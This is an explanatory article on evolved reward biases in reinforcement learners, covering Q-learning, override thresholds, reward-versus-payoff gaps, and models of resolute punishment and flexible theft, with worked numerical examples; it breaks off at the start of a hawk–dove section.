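# Evolved reward biases in reinforcement learners: rigid and flexible behaviour, and what they imply for reward specification

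## How an inherited reward guides learning

An evolved reward bias is an inherited liking for, or aversion to, a particular action or outcome. It forms part of the signal from which an agent, either an animal or a computer simulation of one, learns. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn which actions to prefer from the consequences of its own behaviour. Computer scientists use reinforcement learning to train programs, and psychologists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn. In both cases the agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and learns to repeat the actions that bring more of it.

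Most of the theory takes the reward as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the standard algorithms work with almost any reward of bounded size, and so leave open where rewards come from. For animals, the usual answer is evolution, which Hamidi and Deacon (2025) repeat in *Re-biologizing RL* before asking where evolution itself comes from. But the rewards an animal inherits may not match what is good for it. Some inherited biases give way once the animal has enough experience of an action's results, while others persist even when the action leaves the animal worse off every time.

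### Learning from reward

Suppose a bird can look for food by pecking at bark or digging in soil. Nobody shows it which works better, so it has to try both, compare the results and favour the better one. Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes the task of any reinforcement learner in this way.

Q-learning, a rule that Watkins introduced in 1989, does this with a table of estimates. For every situation s (the "state") and every action a that the agent can take there, the table holds a number Q(s,a). It is the agent's current estimate of how much reward will follow in the long run if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

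new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. At α = 0.1, the new estimate is 90 per cent old estimate and 10 per cent new evidence. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of more distant rewards. Singh and colleagues set it to 0.99 in their simulations, so a reward a hundred steps away still counted for about 37 per cent of its size, whereas at 0.9 it would have counted for almost nothing.

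Because each entry draws on the best entry of the next state, value spreads backwards from a rewarding event to whatever tends to come before it. A bird that finds seeds under a certain bush comes to value the sight of the bush. Psychologists call the seeds a primary reward and the bush a secondary one. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, apply this distinction to reinforcement learning. In their account, evolution supplies the primary rewards, and learned predictions of them act as secondary rewards. An evolved reward bias belongs with the primary rewards, since it is present from the start of life and the learned values build on it.

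An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether it had underrated the others. Singh and colleagues therefore had their agents act at random with a small probability ε and follow the estimates the rest of the time. With enough exploration and a learning rate that shrinks suitably, the estimates converge on the true long-run rewards, and the agent learns the behaviour that collects the most reward. Barto and colleagues note that the shrinking rate is a formal requirement, and that a small fixed rate works well enough in practice. The guarantee applies only to reward, so if the most rewarding action is not the most beneficial one, a learner that works flawlessly will still settle on the wrong action.

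### Two time scales

The payoff of an action is what the agent objectively gains or loses by it, and the agent's reproduction depends on this payoff. The reward is the internal signal from which the agent learns. The two are easy to confuse, and Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the psychologist James Mark Baldwin did so in 1896, when he wrote of "pleasure-giving and beneficial" conditions together. Pleasure is not a feature of the physical world, so a species has to evolve the tendency to feel it under beneficial conditions.

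Batali and Grundy also explain why some of this machinery has to be innate. When learning changes an animal's behaviour, the animal needs a standard for judging whether the change was an improvement. It may have learned that standard too, but then it needed an earlier standard to judge that learning, and so on. The regress ends only at a standard the animal did not learn.

Learning and evolution run at very different speeds. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, an agent adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it meets during its life. In the outer loop, mutation and selection change the reward function itself. The simulation of thieves and victims in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) has this structure. Each agent inherits a reward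 function and learns from its rewards by Q-learning. Agents then reproduce in proportion to the payoffs they have collected, regardless of the rewards they received. Their offspring inherit the reward function, occasionally with a mutation, but nothing that the parent learned.

Fitness depends only on payoffs, not on the discount factor γ. Barto and colleagues stress that γ is part of the agent. In their simulations, fitness is the total amount of food eaten, whatever value of γ the agent learns with. A payoff that arrives late therefore counts in full towards reproduction but is discounted in learning, so an agent can fail to maximise its fitness even when its rewards exactly equal its payoffs.

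Batali and Grundy expect strong selection pressure to close the gap between reward and payoff over time, since an animal with a taste for harmful actions will tend to perform them and leave fewer descendants with the same taste. However, Abrantes and colleagues note that when many agents evolve together, each agent's behaviour changes what is good for the others, so the evolution of the reward function has no clear fixed point to converge on.

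All this assumes that the reward function stays the same within a lifetime, which is open to dispute for animals. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that animals acquire new rewards through learning, based in part on an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so the sugar lost its appeal. When the rats later had a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become a reward in its own right.

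Rigoli's reading may be right, but it assumes that the rats plan by picturing outcomes and weighing them. A Q-learner could behave the same way with an unchanged reward function, because it would have stored a high value for the cue before the sugar turned bad, and no later experience of the cue would have lowered that value yet. Rigoli accepts that experience can change how much an innate reward is worth to an individual but is unlikely to erase it, so treating an inherited bias as constant over a lifetime seems a tolerable first approximation.

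### The override threshold

The simplest way to put a bias into the reward is to add it:

r(s,a) = payoff(s,a) + b(s,a)

The term b(s,a) is the agent's inherited bias for taking action a in state s. It is positive for a liking, negative for an aversion and zero for no bias.

Suppose the bird faces the choice between pecking and digging over and over, and that whichever it picks, the same choice comes round again. Pecking has payoff P, digging has the smaller payoff p, and the bird has inherited a bias b towards digging. If V is the value of facing the choice again, the estimates settle at

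Q(peck) = P + γV

Q(dig) = p + b + γV

The term γV is the same in both lines and cancels. The bird therefore ends up digging whenever p + b is greater than P, that is, whenever

b > P − p

The override threshold is the difference P − p. If the inherited bias is below this threshold, the bird learns from experience to peck. If the bias is above it, the bird keeps choosing the action with the lower payoff however long it lives.

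Suppose pecking has a payoff of 1.0 and digging 0.4, so that the threshold is 0.6, and the bird has a bias of 0.8 towards digging. The rewards are then 1.0 for pecking and 1.2 for digging. Because the bird's learning works properly, every further trial gives it better evidence that digging brings more reward, even though each dig has a payoff 0.6 lower than a peck. If the bird explores at random on a tenth of trials, half of those random choices are pecks, and the average loss is 0.57 per trial. An unbiased bird exploring at the same rate loses 0.03. With a bias of 0.5, digging would bring a reward of 0.9 and the bird would learn to prefer pecking.

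Only the difference in bias between the two actions matters here. Barto and colleagues observe that adding a constant to every reward does not change optimal behaviour, so in the long run a liking of 0.8 for digging has the same effect as an aversion of 0.8 to pecking. The inequality also implies that the size of the bias limits the damage. A bird with a bias of 0.8 will accept losses smaller than 0.8 per trial but not larger ones.

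That ceiling fails when some of the loss comes late. Suppose digging brings a further loss c one step later, and an empty step follows pecking to keep the timing equal. The true loss per trial from digging is now P − p + c, but the learner discounts the late part, so the threshold is only P − p + γc. With c = 1.0 and a short-sighted learner (γ = 0.5), the threshold is 1.1, so a bias of 1.2 is enough to keep the bird digging at a true loss of 1.6 per trial.

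A bias may also multiply the payoff. The agent then prefers digging when the factor exceeds P/p, which is 2.5 in the example. Multiplying leaves a payoff of zero unchanged, and a factor above one makes a negative payoff worse, so an agent needs an additive bias to like an action that only harms it.

Real payoffs vary from trial to trial, so a bias below the threshold can still reduce the bird's payoff. A bias of 0.5, for example, shrinks the gap in reward between the two actions from 0.6 to 0.1. A short run of bad luck at pecking can then make the bird's estimates favour the other action for a while.

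### A biased first estimate

An inheritance can also favour an action without changing the reward. The bird may hatch with a starting-value bias, meaning that its table entry for digging, Q(dig), starts too high. The reward for each dig is still the plain payoff of 0.4.

If this bias is the same size as before, the first estimate is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Suppose the bird already knows that pecking is worth 1.0, α is 0.1, and the future term is left out because it favours neither action. The bird digs, because 1.2 is more than 1.0. It receives 0.4, and the estimate falls to 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.12. A second dig lowers it to about 1.05 and a third to 0.98, which is below 1.0, so the bird pecks from then on. It loses 0.6 in payoff on each of the three digs, or 1.8 in total. The bird with the reward bias loses about 570 over a thousand trials.

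The table covers both birds. The bird with the reward bias starts with a correct estimate of 0.4 for digging, and at first it digs only when exploring.

| Digs so far | Estimate with a reward bias of 0.8 | Estimate with a starting-value bias of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

After n digs, the starting-value bias has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ, and the reward bias has raised the other bird's estimate by the same amount that the first has fallen. By the fourteenth dig, the bird that began with an accurate estimate has learned to make the worse choice.

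The speed of the correction depends on the learning rate and on what the bird already knows about pecking. At a learning rate of 0.01, the over-optimistic bird needs 29 digs instead of three. These figures assume that it already knows what pecking is worth. If its estimate for pecking begins at zero instead, its estimate for digging falls towards 0.4 but never reaches zero, so a bird that never explored would keep digging for life. A bird that explores on a tenth of trials needs about five pecks before its estimate for pecking overtakes its estimate for digging, and it takes around a hundred trials to make that many pecks.

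Mistaken aversions are harder to correct. A bird whose first estimate of a good action is too low has no reason to try it, so it gets no evidence that the estimate is wrong. An agent can in principle correct an inherited estimate, but only if it tries the action.

### Rigid and flexible behaviour

Behaviour is flexible if learning adjusts it to its actual payoff, and rigid if it stays the same when that payoff changes. A starting-value bias leaves behaviour flexible, given some exploration, and so does a reward bias below the override threshold. With a reward bias above the threshold, the agent still learns, and this learning makes its behaviour rigid.

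Whether behaviour is rigid or flexible depends on the range of payoffs. The bird with a bias of 0.8 keeps digging if the payoff of digging falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but not if it falls to 0.1, because the reward for digging is then 0.9, less than the reward for pecking. A bird with a pure digging reflex would dig regardless, so the two birds behave differently only once the payoffs change enough. A bias and a reflex may also differ in which actions they allow. An animal with an inherited liking for an outcome, such as a sweet taste, can learn new ways of getting it, so its aim is rigid but its actions are flexible.

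The simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues produced both rigid and flexible behaviour. Its agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong to unlearn, and a bias against stealing that was weak enough to unlearn quickly. *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), a later study of the same kind of conflict, describes the trade-off in general terms. Flexibility lets an agent treat different opponents differently, but in competitive games it can also lead the agent to make systematically poor choices.

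### Where the idea came from

In some work on learning and evolution, the learner's standards did not evolve. Batali and Grundy point out that in Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 model, the experimenter decided when an organism had learned the solution and should stop. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could happen with natural selection as the only feedback. They answered with an algorithm they called evolutionary reinforcement learning, which Abrantes and colleagues date to 1991.

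Each simulated organism inherited two neural networks. The action network selected the organism's actions, and learning changed its inherited weights. The evaluation network scored the results to guide that learning, and its own weights stayed fixed for life. Experience could therefore change an organism's inherited habits but not its goals, which is close to the division between a starting-value bias and a reward bias. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together did better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

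Their evaluation networks had an easy task, though. Batali and Grundy note that the inputs included the organism's health and energy, which determined which organisms died and which reproduced. Their own simulations used abstract worlds of sixteen states and four actions, in which no input directly indicated what mattered for fitness. In one world, each state was a string of four binary digits, each action flipped one digit, and fitness was highest when exactly two digits were ones. In some simulations the agents still evolved fairly accurate evaluations. These evaluations also tended to misrepresent the world in systematic ways, and the distortions often made the agents' behaviour more adaptive. This is evidence against treating every gap between reward and payoff as an error that selection has not yet removed.

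### Why a costly bias might persist

Such a distortion is unlikely to help a solitary bird whose payoffs are fixed. With a bias of 0.8, the bird loses 0.6 on nearly every trial. A competitor with a bias of 0.5 avoids this loss, so selection should favour it. If a bias above the threshold still persists, some part of this account must be wrong, and researchers have proposed four possibilities.

Payoffs are not fixed when they depend on other agents who are also learning. A victim who retaliates at a loss after every theft may teach thieves to stay away, and can gain more from the end of the thefts than it lost by retaliating. Such commitment is a disposition to act against one's immediate interest that is beneficial because others adapt to it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) finds that learners who pursue only their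 own payoff are evolutionarily unstable in most of the classical two-player repeated games. Experience alone may not lead an agent to the benefits of commitment. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* (2019), a study of joint investment, shows that partners can respond too slowly for reward learning to take their response into account.

The learner's own limits may also be the problem. Digging might bring a benefit hundreds of steps later that the bird's discounting reduces almost to zero, or the bird's life may be too short for its estimates to settle. A reward that differs from the payoff can then correct the learner's error. Singh and colleagues give a formal account of which reward is best for a given learner.

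On the same account, an inherited reward can also store knowledge about a stable environment. If digging has long been the better method in every generation, a bird that hatches with a liking for it does not have to discover this by trial and error. The bias looks like a disadvantage only when someone observes the bird after the soil has changed, whether naturally or in an experiment.

Finally, selection may have had little or nothing to act on. Wiles, Watson and colleagues (2005), in *Transient Phenomena in Learning and Evolution*, discuss vitamin C. Many animals make their own, but monkeys, apes and humans carry a broken version of a gene they would need to do so. The hypothesis is that a diet rich in fruit once masked the gene's effect, so losing it did no harm at the time. A reward bias could drift in a similar way. In the two-action example, biases of 0.1 and 0.5 lead to the same settled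 behaviour, and so do biases of 0.7 and 7, so selection has almost no effect on the size of a bias except near the threshold. Similarly, a bird that never comes across soil is not harmed by its liking for digging.

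## Punishing thieves: a bias that learning cannot undo

An animal that chases off a thief after the food has gone gets nothing back. The chase uses energy and may cause injury, so an animal that learned only from the immediate results of retaliating would learn to stop. According to the commitment explanation, an inherited liking for retaliation benefits the animal because the thief also learns from being chased, but only if the liking is strong enough that the animal keeps retaliating despite its own bad experiences of doing so.

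### Retaliation as a commitment

In a 1995 review of punishment in animal societies, the zoologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker argued that social animals commonly harm those who harm them. They argued that this benefits the victim because the offender then tends not to repeat the offence. Morris and colleagues start from a classic model of this conflict, in which victims punish rigidly.

The economist Robert Frank made a related argument about human emotions in 1988. A person who took revenge only when it was worthwhile would often let an offence go, and anyone who knew this could exploit them. A person prone to anger will retaliate even when doing so leaves them worse off, so other people have reason to be careful around them. In Frank's account, the anger is useful because it does not depend on whether retaliating is worthwhile on a particular occasion.

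In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, Wiegman counts Frank among several theorists who see revenge as an evolved drive towards benefits that people cannot reliably foresee. Wiegman himself describes a motive close to a reward bias. In his account, an angry person does not usually calculate the distant benefits of payback, and has to make an effort to hold back even when retaliating will bring no food, shelter or other material gain.

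### The game and the simulation

Morris and colleagues model the conflict as a game between a thief and a victim. In each round, the thief can steal an amount s from the victim or leave it alone. The victim can then do nothing or give up an amount c to inflict a loss p on the thief. The same pair plays for N rounds. Because p is larger than s, a thief that is punished for every theft would do better not to steal.

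If two perfectly rational players knew the number of rounds, the victim would never deter the thief. In the last round the victim has nothing to gain from punishing, so the thief steals. Punishing in the second-to-last round cannot change that, so the thief steals then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Learners repeat what has brought them reward instead of reasoning ahead like this, so a thief can learn that stealing from a certain victim is a bad idea.

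Most earlier models of social evolution gave their agents innate strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. MacGlashan and colleagues instead used Q-learning agents, citing behavioural and neural evidence that learning plays a substantial role in social behaviour. These agents reproduce according to payoff, not reward, so a victim doesn't gain offspring merely by liking punishment. It will leave fewer descendants than a victim that lets thieves go unless punishing them prevents enough theft to make up for the payoff it loses by punishing.

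Under these conditions, the typical bias towards punishing was too strong to unlearn. Agents could still unlearn the typical bias against theft, so a thief could learn that its victim did not punish and go on to exploit it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from either study. Suppose each theft moves 2 points from the victim to the thief, each punishment takes 1 point from the victim and 3 from the thief, and the pair meets for 100 rounds. A flexible thief stops after 10 punished thefts, while a resolute thief never stops. A resolute victim punishes every theft, and a non-punisher punishes none.

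Each punished theft costs the victim 3, made up of the 2 it lost and the 1 it paid to punish. The victim's total losses are then:

| | Flexible thief | Resolute thief |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute punisher | 30 | 300 |
| Non-punisher | 200 | 200 |

If f is the share of thieves who are flexible, the punisher loses 30f + 300(1 − f) on average. This is less than the 200 it would lose without punishing when f is greater than 100/270, or about 37 per cent. If all thieves are flexible, punishing saves 170 over the 100 rounds, even though the punisher makes a loss on every punishment.

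### Why experience does not teach victims to punish

A victim that learns only from immediate reward cannot learn the benefit of punishing, because that benefit arrives in later rounds. Once a theft has happened, doing nothing brings a reward of 0 and punishing brings −1, so the override threshold is 1. With an inherited bias of 0.8 towards punishing, the reward for each punishment is −0.2, and the victim eventually stops punishing. With a bias of 1.2, the reward is +0.2, and the victim punishes for as long as thefts continue.

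A victim that takes later rewards into account has a better chance, at least on paper. Suppose it somehow knew that ten punishments would end the thefts. It would then be choosing whether to pay 1 in each of the next ten rounds in order to save 2 in every round after that. With a discount factor γ, and ignoring the end of the game, the bargain is worth taking when

2γ¹⁰ > 1 − γ¹⁰

which requires γ to be above about 0.896. A victim with a γ of 0.8 would turn the bargain down despite knowing exactly how the thief would react, and would need a bias above 0.76 to accept it. At 0.99 it would accept without any bias.

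So a sufficiently far-sighted victim that understood thieves would not need the bias. A Q-learner starts without that understanding and would have to punish many times in a row to acquire it. The victim cannot observe the thief's estimates, which store what the thief has learned so far. After three or four punishments the thief is still stealing, and punishing has brought the victim only losses.

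Random exploration will not teach a victim to punish thieves once it has learned not to. If the victim chooses at random on a tenth of rounds, it punishes about one theft in twenty. This lowers the thief's average reward per theft only from 2 to 1.85, so the thief still has no incentive to stop. The victim learns that punishing has no effect, which is true of punishment this sporadic. It would have to punish consistently to see a different result.

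This is the strongest part of the commitment explanation. It accounts for why a useful disposition would have to be inherited, and why it would be inherited as a bias above the threshold, because a starting-value bias would fade during the ten losing rounds or soon afterwards.

### Why thieves stay flexible

The same calculation works for the thief. Suppose it inherits a bias a towards stealing, which is negative if the thief is averse to stealing. An unpunished theft then brings a reward of 2 + a, a punished one brings −1 + a, and leaving the victim alone brings 0. A thief with a bias between −2 and 1 will learn to steal from non-punishers and leave punishers alone. If the bias is above 1 it steals from everyone, and if it is below −2 it steals from nobody.

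When victims vary, selection should favour thieves inside this range, because a thief that never stole would miss a gain of 200 from each non-punisher it met, and a thief that never stopped would lose 100 to each resolute punisher.

One plausible reason the simulated thieves evolved an aversion to stealing, even one weak enough to unlearn, is that it reduces the number of punished thefts before they learn to stop. Consider a thief with a learning rate of 0.1 that initially expects the reward of an unpunished theft, leaving out the future term. With no bias, its estimate starts at 2 and each punished theft gives a reward of −1, so it steals 11 times before the estimate drops below zero. With an aversion of 1, the estimate starts at 1 and each punished theft gives −2, so it stops after four thefts, having lost 4 in payoff instead of 11. It still finds stealing from a non-punisher rewarding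 and continues. Where most victims punish, a mild aversion therefore limits the thief's losses, but an aversion above 2 would make it forgo the gains from victims who do not.

### Which side gives way

The conflict could settle with resolute victims and flexible thieves, or with thieves who steal whatever happens and victims who learn that punishing them is pointless. Both arrangements are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In the worked example, a thief facing a resolute punisher loses 10 if flexible and 100 if not. A victim facing a resolute thief loses 200 if it never punishes and 300 if it always does.

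Morris and colleagues argue that the learning dynamics decide between the two, and that what matters most is who backs down first when both players are flexible. The worked example shows why. The thief still gives up after 10 punished thefts. The flexible victim gives up after either 5 punishments (before the thief) or 20 (after the thief). Each cell below gives the thief's total payoff followed by the victim's.

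| Thief and victim | Victim's limit is 5 | Victim's limit is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | +185, −205 | −10, −30 |
| Resolute thief, flexible victim | +185, −205 | +140, −220 |
| Flexible thief, resolute victim | −10, −30 | −10, −30 |
| Both resolute | −100, −300 | −100, −300 |

Rigidity evolves in whichever role would otherwise lose by learning. Suppose everyone starts out flexible and victims back down first. A resolute mutant victim, one that never backs down, improves its payoff from −205 to −30. A resolute mutant thief gains nothing, because flexible thieves were already winning. Resolute victims therefore spread, and thieves do best to stay flexible. If thieves back down first instead, a resolute thief improves its payoff from −10 to +140, and a resolute victim gains nothing.

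Among simple reward learners, victims should usually give up punishing before thieves give up stealing. A thief that has got away with stealing expects it to bring a reward of 2, and needs about ten bad experiences before it stops. Punishing has never brought the victim an immediate gain. If the victim starts by estimating the value of punishing at zero, punishing once makes that estimate negative and the victim stops. This fits the resolute punishers that MacGlashan and colleagues found.

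The opposite arrangement, with resolute thieves and flexible victims, can also collapse if victims back down first. Flexible thieves do as well as resolute ones against flexible victims, and much better against the occasional resolute victim. Flexible thieves can therefore become more common, and once they make up more than 35 per cent of all thieves, victims do better by punishing resolutely.

One objection is that a victim could be patient without being completely rigid. A victim that gave up after 15 punishments would still outlast a flexible thief and lose only 30. It would lose 215 to a resolute thief, compared with 300 for a resolute victim, and it would never do worse than the resolute victim. Learning could even produce such patience. With a learning rate of 0.1, a bias of 0.9 and a starting estimate of 0.4, a victim gives up after 16 punishments.

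However, patient victims are vulnerable if thieves can evolve in response. Against a victim that gives up after 15 punishments, a thief that persists gains 155, while one that quits after ten loses 10. More persistent thieves therefore spread, which favours more patient victims, and the cycle repeats. Thieves have no reason to persist against a victim that never gives up. But as long as all thieves quit after ten rounds, patient victims do as well as those that never give up, so never giving up is an advantage only if some thieves hold out longer. The case for a bias that experience can never overcome is therefore somewhat weaker than the case for one that experience cannot overcome quickly.

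Resolute punishing is not guaranteed to evolve gradually either. If every flexible thief quits after exactly ten punished thefts, a victim that punishes only nine times gets no benefit and loses 209, which is worse than the 200 it would lose by never punishing. Small increases in persistence would therefore be harmful unless some thieves gave up after one or two punishments. André (2023) makes gradual evolution central to a different theory of how populations arrive at one equilibrium among many. On this theory, evolution cannot gradually build strategies that benefit an individual only because others already use them. The learning dynamics might determine which equilibrium populations are more likely to reach without explaining how the first resolute victims arose.

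Other models differ on whether punishers would take over completely. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model*, where players interact anonymously within randomly formed groups, players with a preference for punishing either dominate the population or disappear. In *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2008), where players sometimes make mistakes and sometimes misread each other, there are equilibria with both vengeful and non-vengeful types. A mixed population would help keep thieves flexible, because some victims would always be worth robbing.

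### How people play

MacGlashan and colleagues also ran a behavioural experiment with human participants. The results were qualitatively similar to those of the simulation, with flexible theft and resolute punishment. The 2017 study again combined reinforcement learning simulations with a behavioural experiment, and added an evolutionary analysis.

The match between people and simulated agents gives some support to the commitment explanation, because a victim who simply learned from the results of each punishment should have given up. But the match is only in the pattern of behaviour, so we can't use it to estimate how strong the human bias is or how costly punishing would have to become before people stopped. The two studies also share three authors and the same basic approach, so the second is not fully independent of the first.

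Other evidence also suggests that people are flexible about selfish behaviour. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites a meta-analysis by Burton-Chellew and West of 237 public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common pot. When it was easier to learn that contributing nothing paid best, people learned it more quickly. They adjusted to their payoffs much as a flexible thief should, although they were not thieves.

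Persistent punishment is the harder half of the pattern to interpret. An adult who keeps punishing in a laboratory may have inherited a liking for it, or may have learned years ago that giving in invites more trouble. Morris and colleagues' argument concerns what selection would favour, but an experiment on adults cannot by itself establish that selection produced the behaviour.

People can learn some tastes of this kind from others. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports two experiments with a variant of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject the offer. Participants responded on behalf of a "Teacher" whose tolerance of unfairness the experimenters had varied. They came to share the Teacher's dislike of unfair offers, even when the unfairness was to their own advantage. A model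 that inferred the structure of the Teacher's preferences explained this better than simple reinforcement learning did. These results don't show that people learn to like punishing thieves, but they make it less safe to assume by default that the liking is inherited.

Another question is what exactly people find rewarding. Live Science's *We Punish Out of a Desire for Fairness, Not Revenge* describes an experiment in which Nichola Raihani and Katherine McAuliffe paired 560 volunteers for an online game. One player could steal 20 cents from the other, who could then pay 10 cents to take 30 from the thief, the same proportions as in the worked example. The researchers wanted to know whether victims punished the theft itself or punished thieves who ended up better off than their victims. They concluded that the motive was fairness.

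If they are right, the human bias is a response to falling behind rather than to being robbed. The two are hard to tell apart when players start with equal amounts, because a theft of 20 cents puts the thief 40 cents ahead and punishment cuts that lead to 20 cents. But a victim who was already much richer than the thief would feel no urge to punish, and thieves could learn to target such people. An aversion to inequality would therefore deter theft in only some conflicts, whereas a bias towards punishing theft would deter it in all of them.

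### What the argument depends on

The figure of 37 per cent came from one set of numbers. More generally, if a flexible thief stops after n punished thefts, punishing pays when

f > Nc / [(N − n)(s + c)]

The next table changes one quantity at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Share of flexible thieves needed |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 1,000 rounds | 34% |
| 20 rounds | 67% |
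| 15 rounds or fewer | Punishing never pays |
| Punishing costs 0.5 | 22% |
| Punishing costs 4 | 74% |
| Punishing costs 18 or more | Punishing never pays |
| Thieves stop after 30 punished thefts | 48% |
| Thieves stop after 67 or more | Punishing never pays |

The number of rounds matters most when it is small. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the required share, because the share cannot fall below c/(s + c), or one third. Reducing it from 100 to 20 almost doubles the share. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes two experiments, neither longer than ten rounds, in which the chance to punish soon reduced cheating but left the players poorer overall. The players were contributing to a joint benefit, not robbing each other, so the formula does not apply directly, but it would lead us to expect a loss over so few rounds.

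Meetings also have to be counted separately for each pair. If a thief divides its 100 rounds equally among five victims, each of them meets it only 20 times. If the thief cannot tell them apart, a lone punisher among the five has little effect. Only a fifth of thefts are punished and an average theft still brings 1.4, so the thief keeps stealing. The punisher bears the full loss from punishing but gets almost no deterrence in return.

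Punishment can work in a group even if each member is less resolute than a lone victim would need to be. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* simulated groups of five in which agents could punish free riders, with an expected 50 repeat encounters. In a sample run, the probability that an agent would punish rose from 0.1 to only about 0.2, but with four potential punishers there was a 59 per cent chance that at least one would act. The members also shared the burden of punishing, whereas a victim facing a thief alone bears all of it.

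The cost of punishing, c, affects both the share of flexible thieves needed and the size of the bias. A victim that learns from immediate reward keeps punishing only if its bias is greater than c, so a bias of 1.2 would no longer be enough at a cost of 4. This limit may be useful when the thief is much larger than usual and retaliation would be dangerous, because a victim with a moderate bias learns to back off, while one with an enormous bias keeps fighting.

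Some victims need no bias toward punishment because they can respond in a way that sacrifices less of their own payoff. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses whether to give up some payoff to help the other, a player can stop helping a partner who does not help back. *Direct reciprocity with costly punishment* adds the option of giving up some payoff to harm the partner. When helping reduces a player's own payoff more than punishing does, the only cooperative equilibrium among strategies that respond to the partner's last move is generous tit-for-tat, which returns help and sometimes forgives a refusal. Wiegman makes the related point that ordinary self-interest is enough to motivate tit-for-tat, because refusing to help a partner who refuses also yields a higher payoff. The victim of a theft has no help to withhold, so a victim in the theft game needs a liking for punishment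 itself.

The argument depends above all on the thief's ability to learn. Punishment must hurt the thief more than it gains by stealing, or it has nothing to learn. The thief must also have an alternative, since an animal that will starve without stolen food may steal however harshly it is punished. Finally, it must learn from the results of its own actions. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma*, model populations in which some agents learn by Q-learning and others conform to those around them. A thief that conformed would keep stealing from a resolute victim as long as other thieves kept stealing.

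A resolute victim retaliates without first checking whether the offender can learn. Wiegman is inclined to treat "vending machine rage" as a form of payback, although a vending machine cannot learn from being kicked. He also counts redirected aggression as payback. On the commitment explanation, these behaviours are by-products of a disposition that was beneficial on average because most of the individuals who provoked it could learn.

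Frank's account of emotions would relax some of these conditions. If a thief can see that a victim is prone to rage, it may not need ten punishments to learn this. In the example, the resolute victim would then avoid losing 30 to teach each flexible thief, and deterrence could work in a single meeting. But a visible sign of anger protects the victim only while it is hard to fake. The simulated thieves learned from experience, so the reinforcement-learning version requires repeated meetings but not honest signals.

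### Retaliation without deterrence

Retaliation might benefit a victim even when the thief learns nothing. Undark (2018) discusses the possibility that punishment began as spite, in which an individual accepts a loss to inflict a bigger one on a competitor. Selection can favour spite because evolutionary success depends on having more offspring than others. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton also note in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that evolution may favour preferences for reducing other agents' fitness.

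Punishment could work as spite in the worked example. Against a resolute thief, a non-punisher finishes with −200 and the thief with +200, a gap of 400. A resolute punisher finishes with −300 and the thief with −100, a gap of 200. If the two were competing for a single breeding site, the punisher might be better off for punishing, even though it loses an extra 100. In a large population, the thief's loss would hardly affect the victim's standing, and the victim would be 100 worse off than every victim that let the thief go. Spite therefore works best among a few close competitors, whereas deterrence can work in a population of any size if the same individuals keep meeting.

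Wiegman proposes another origin, in contests over resources such as territory and mates. In the standard model of these contests, the war of attrition, both sides lose more the longer they continue, and the last to give up wins the resource. He argues that such contests explain payback in many animals better than deterrence does. One of his reasons is that one family of deterrence theories requires the victim to distinguish deliberate from accidental harm, an ability researchers have shown in only a handful of species besides humans.

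That objection is weaker against the reward-bias version. A Q-learning victim needs only to recognise a theft and find punishing rewarding, and Wiegman himself accepts that a rat could deter a competitor without judging its intentions. The war of attrition also resembles the contest between patient victims and persistent thieves, in which the side that gives up first loses. But the winner of a war of attrition gains the resource in the present contest, so persistence can be worthwhile even if the two never meet again, whereas a victim whose food is already gone can gain only from the thefts that its retaliation prevents.

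## Other games: biases that change how partners learn

A victim that punishes a thief gains only the thief's later restraint. In many other conflicts, such as when two birds want the same piece of food, fighting sometimes brings the food and sometimes an injury. An inherited bias can still benefit a bird in these contests by changing what other birds learn, but the bias that evolves may be mild, and the animals that carry it may keep learning.

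### Contests over food

McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, simulated groups of animals that learn how to compete. One of their examples is the hawk–dove game, in which two animals meet over an item of value V and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove). If both play hawk, the winner takes the item and the loser pays an injury cost C. A hawk takes the item from a dove unopposed, and between two doves chance decides. With V = 2 and C = 4, the values in the simulations, the average payoffs are:

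| Own action | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

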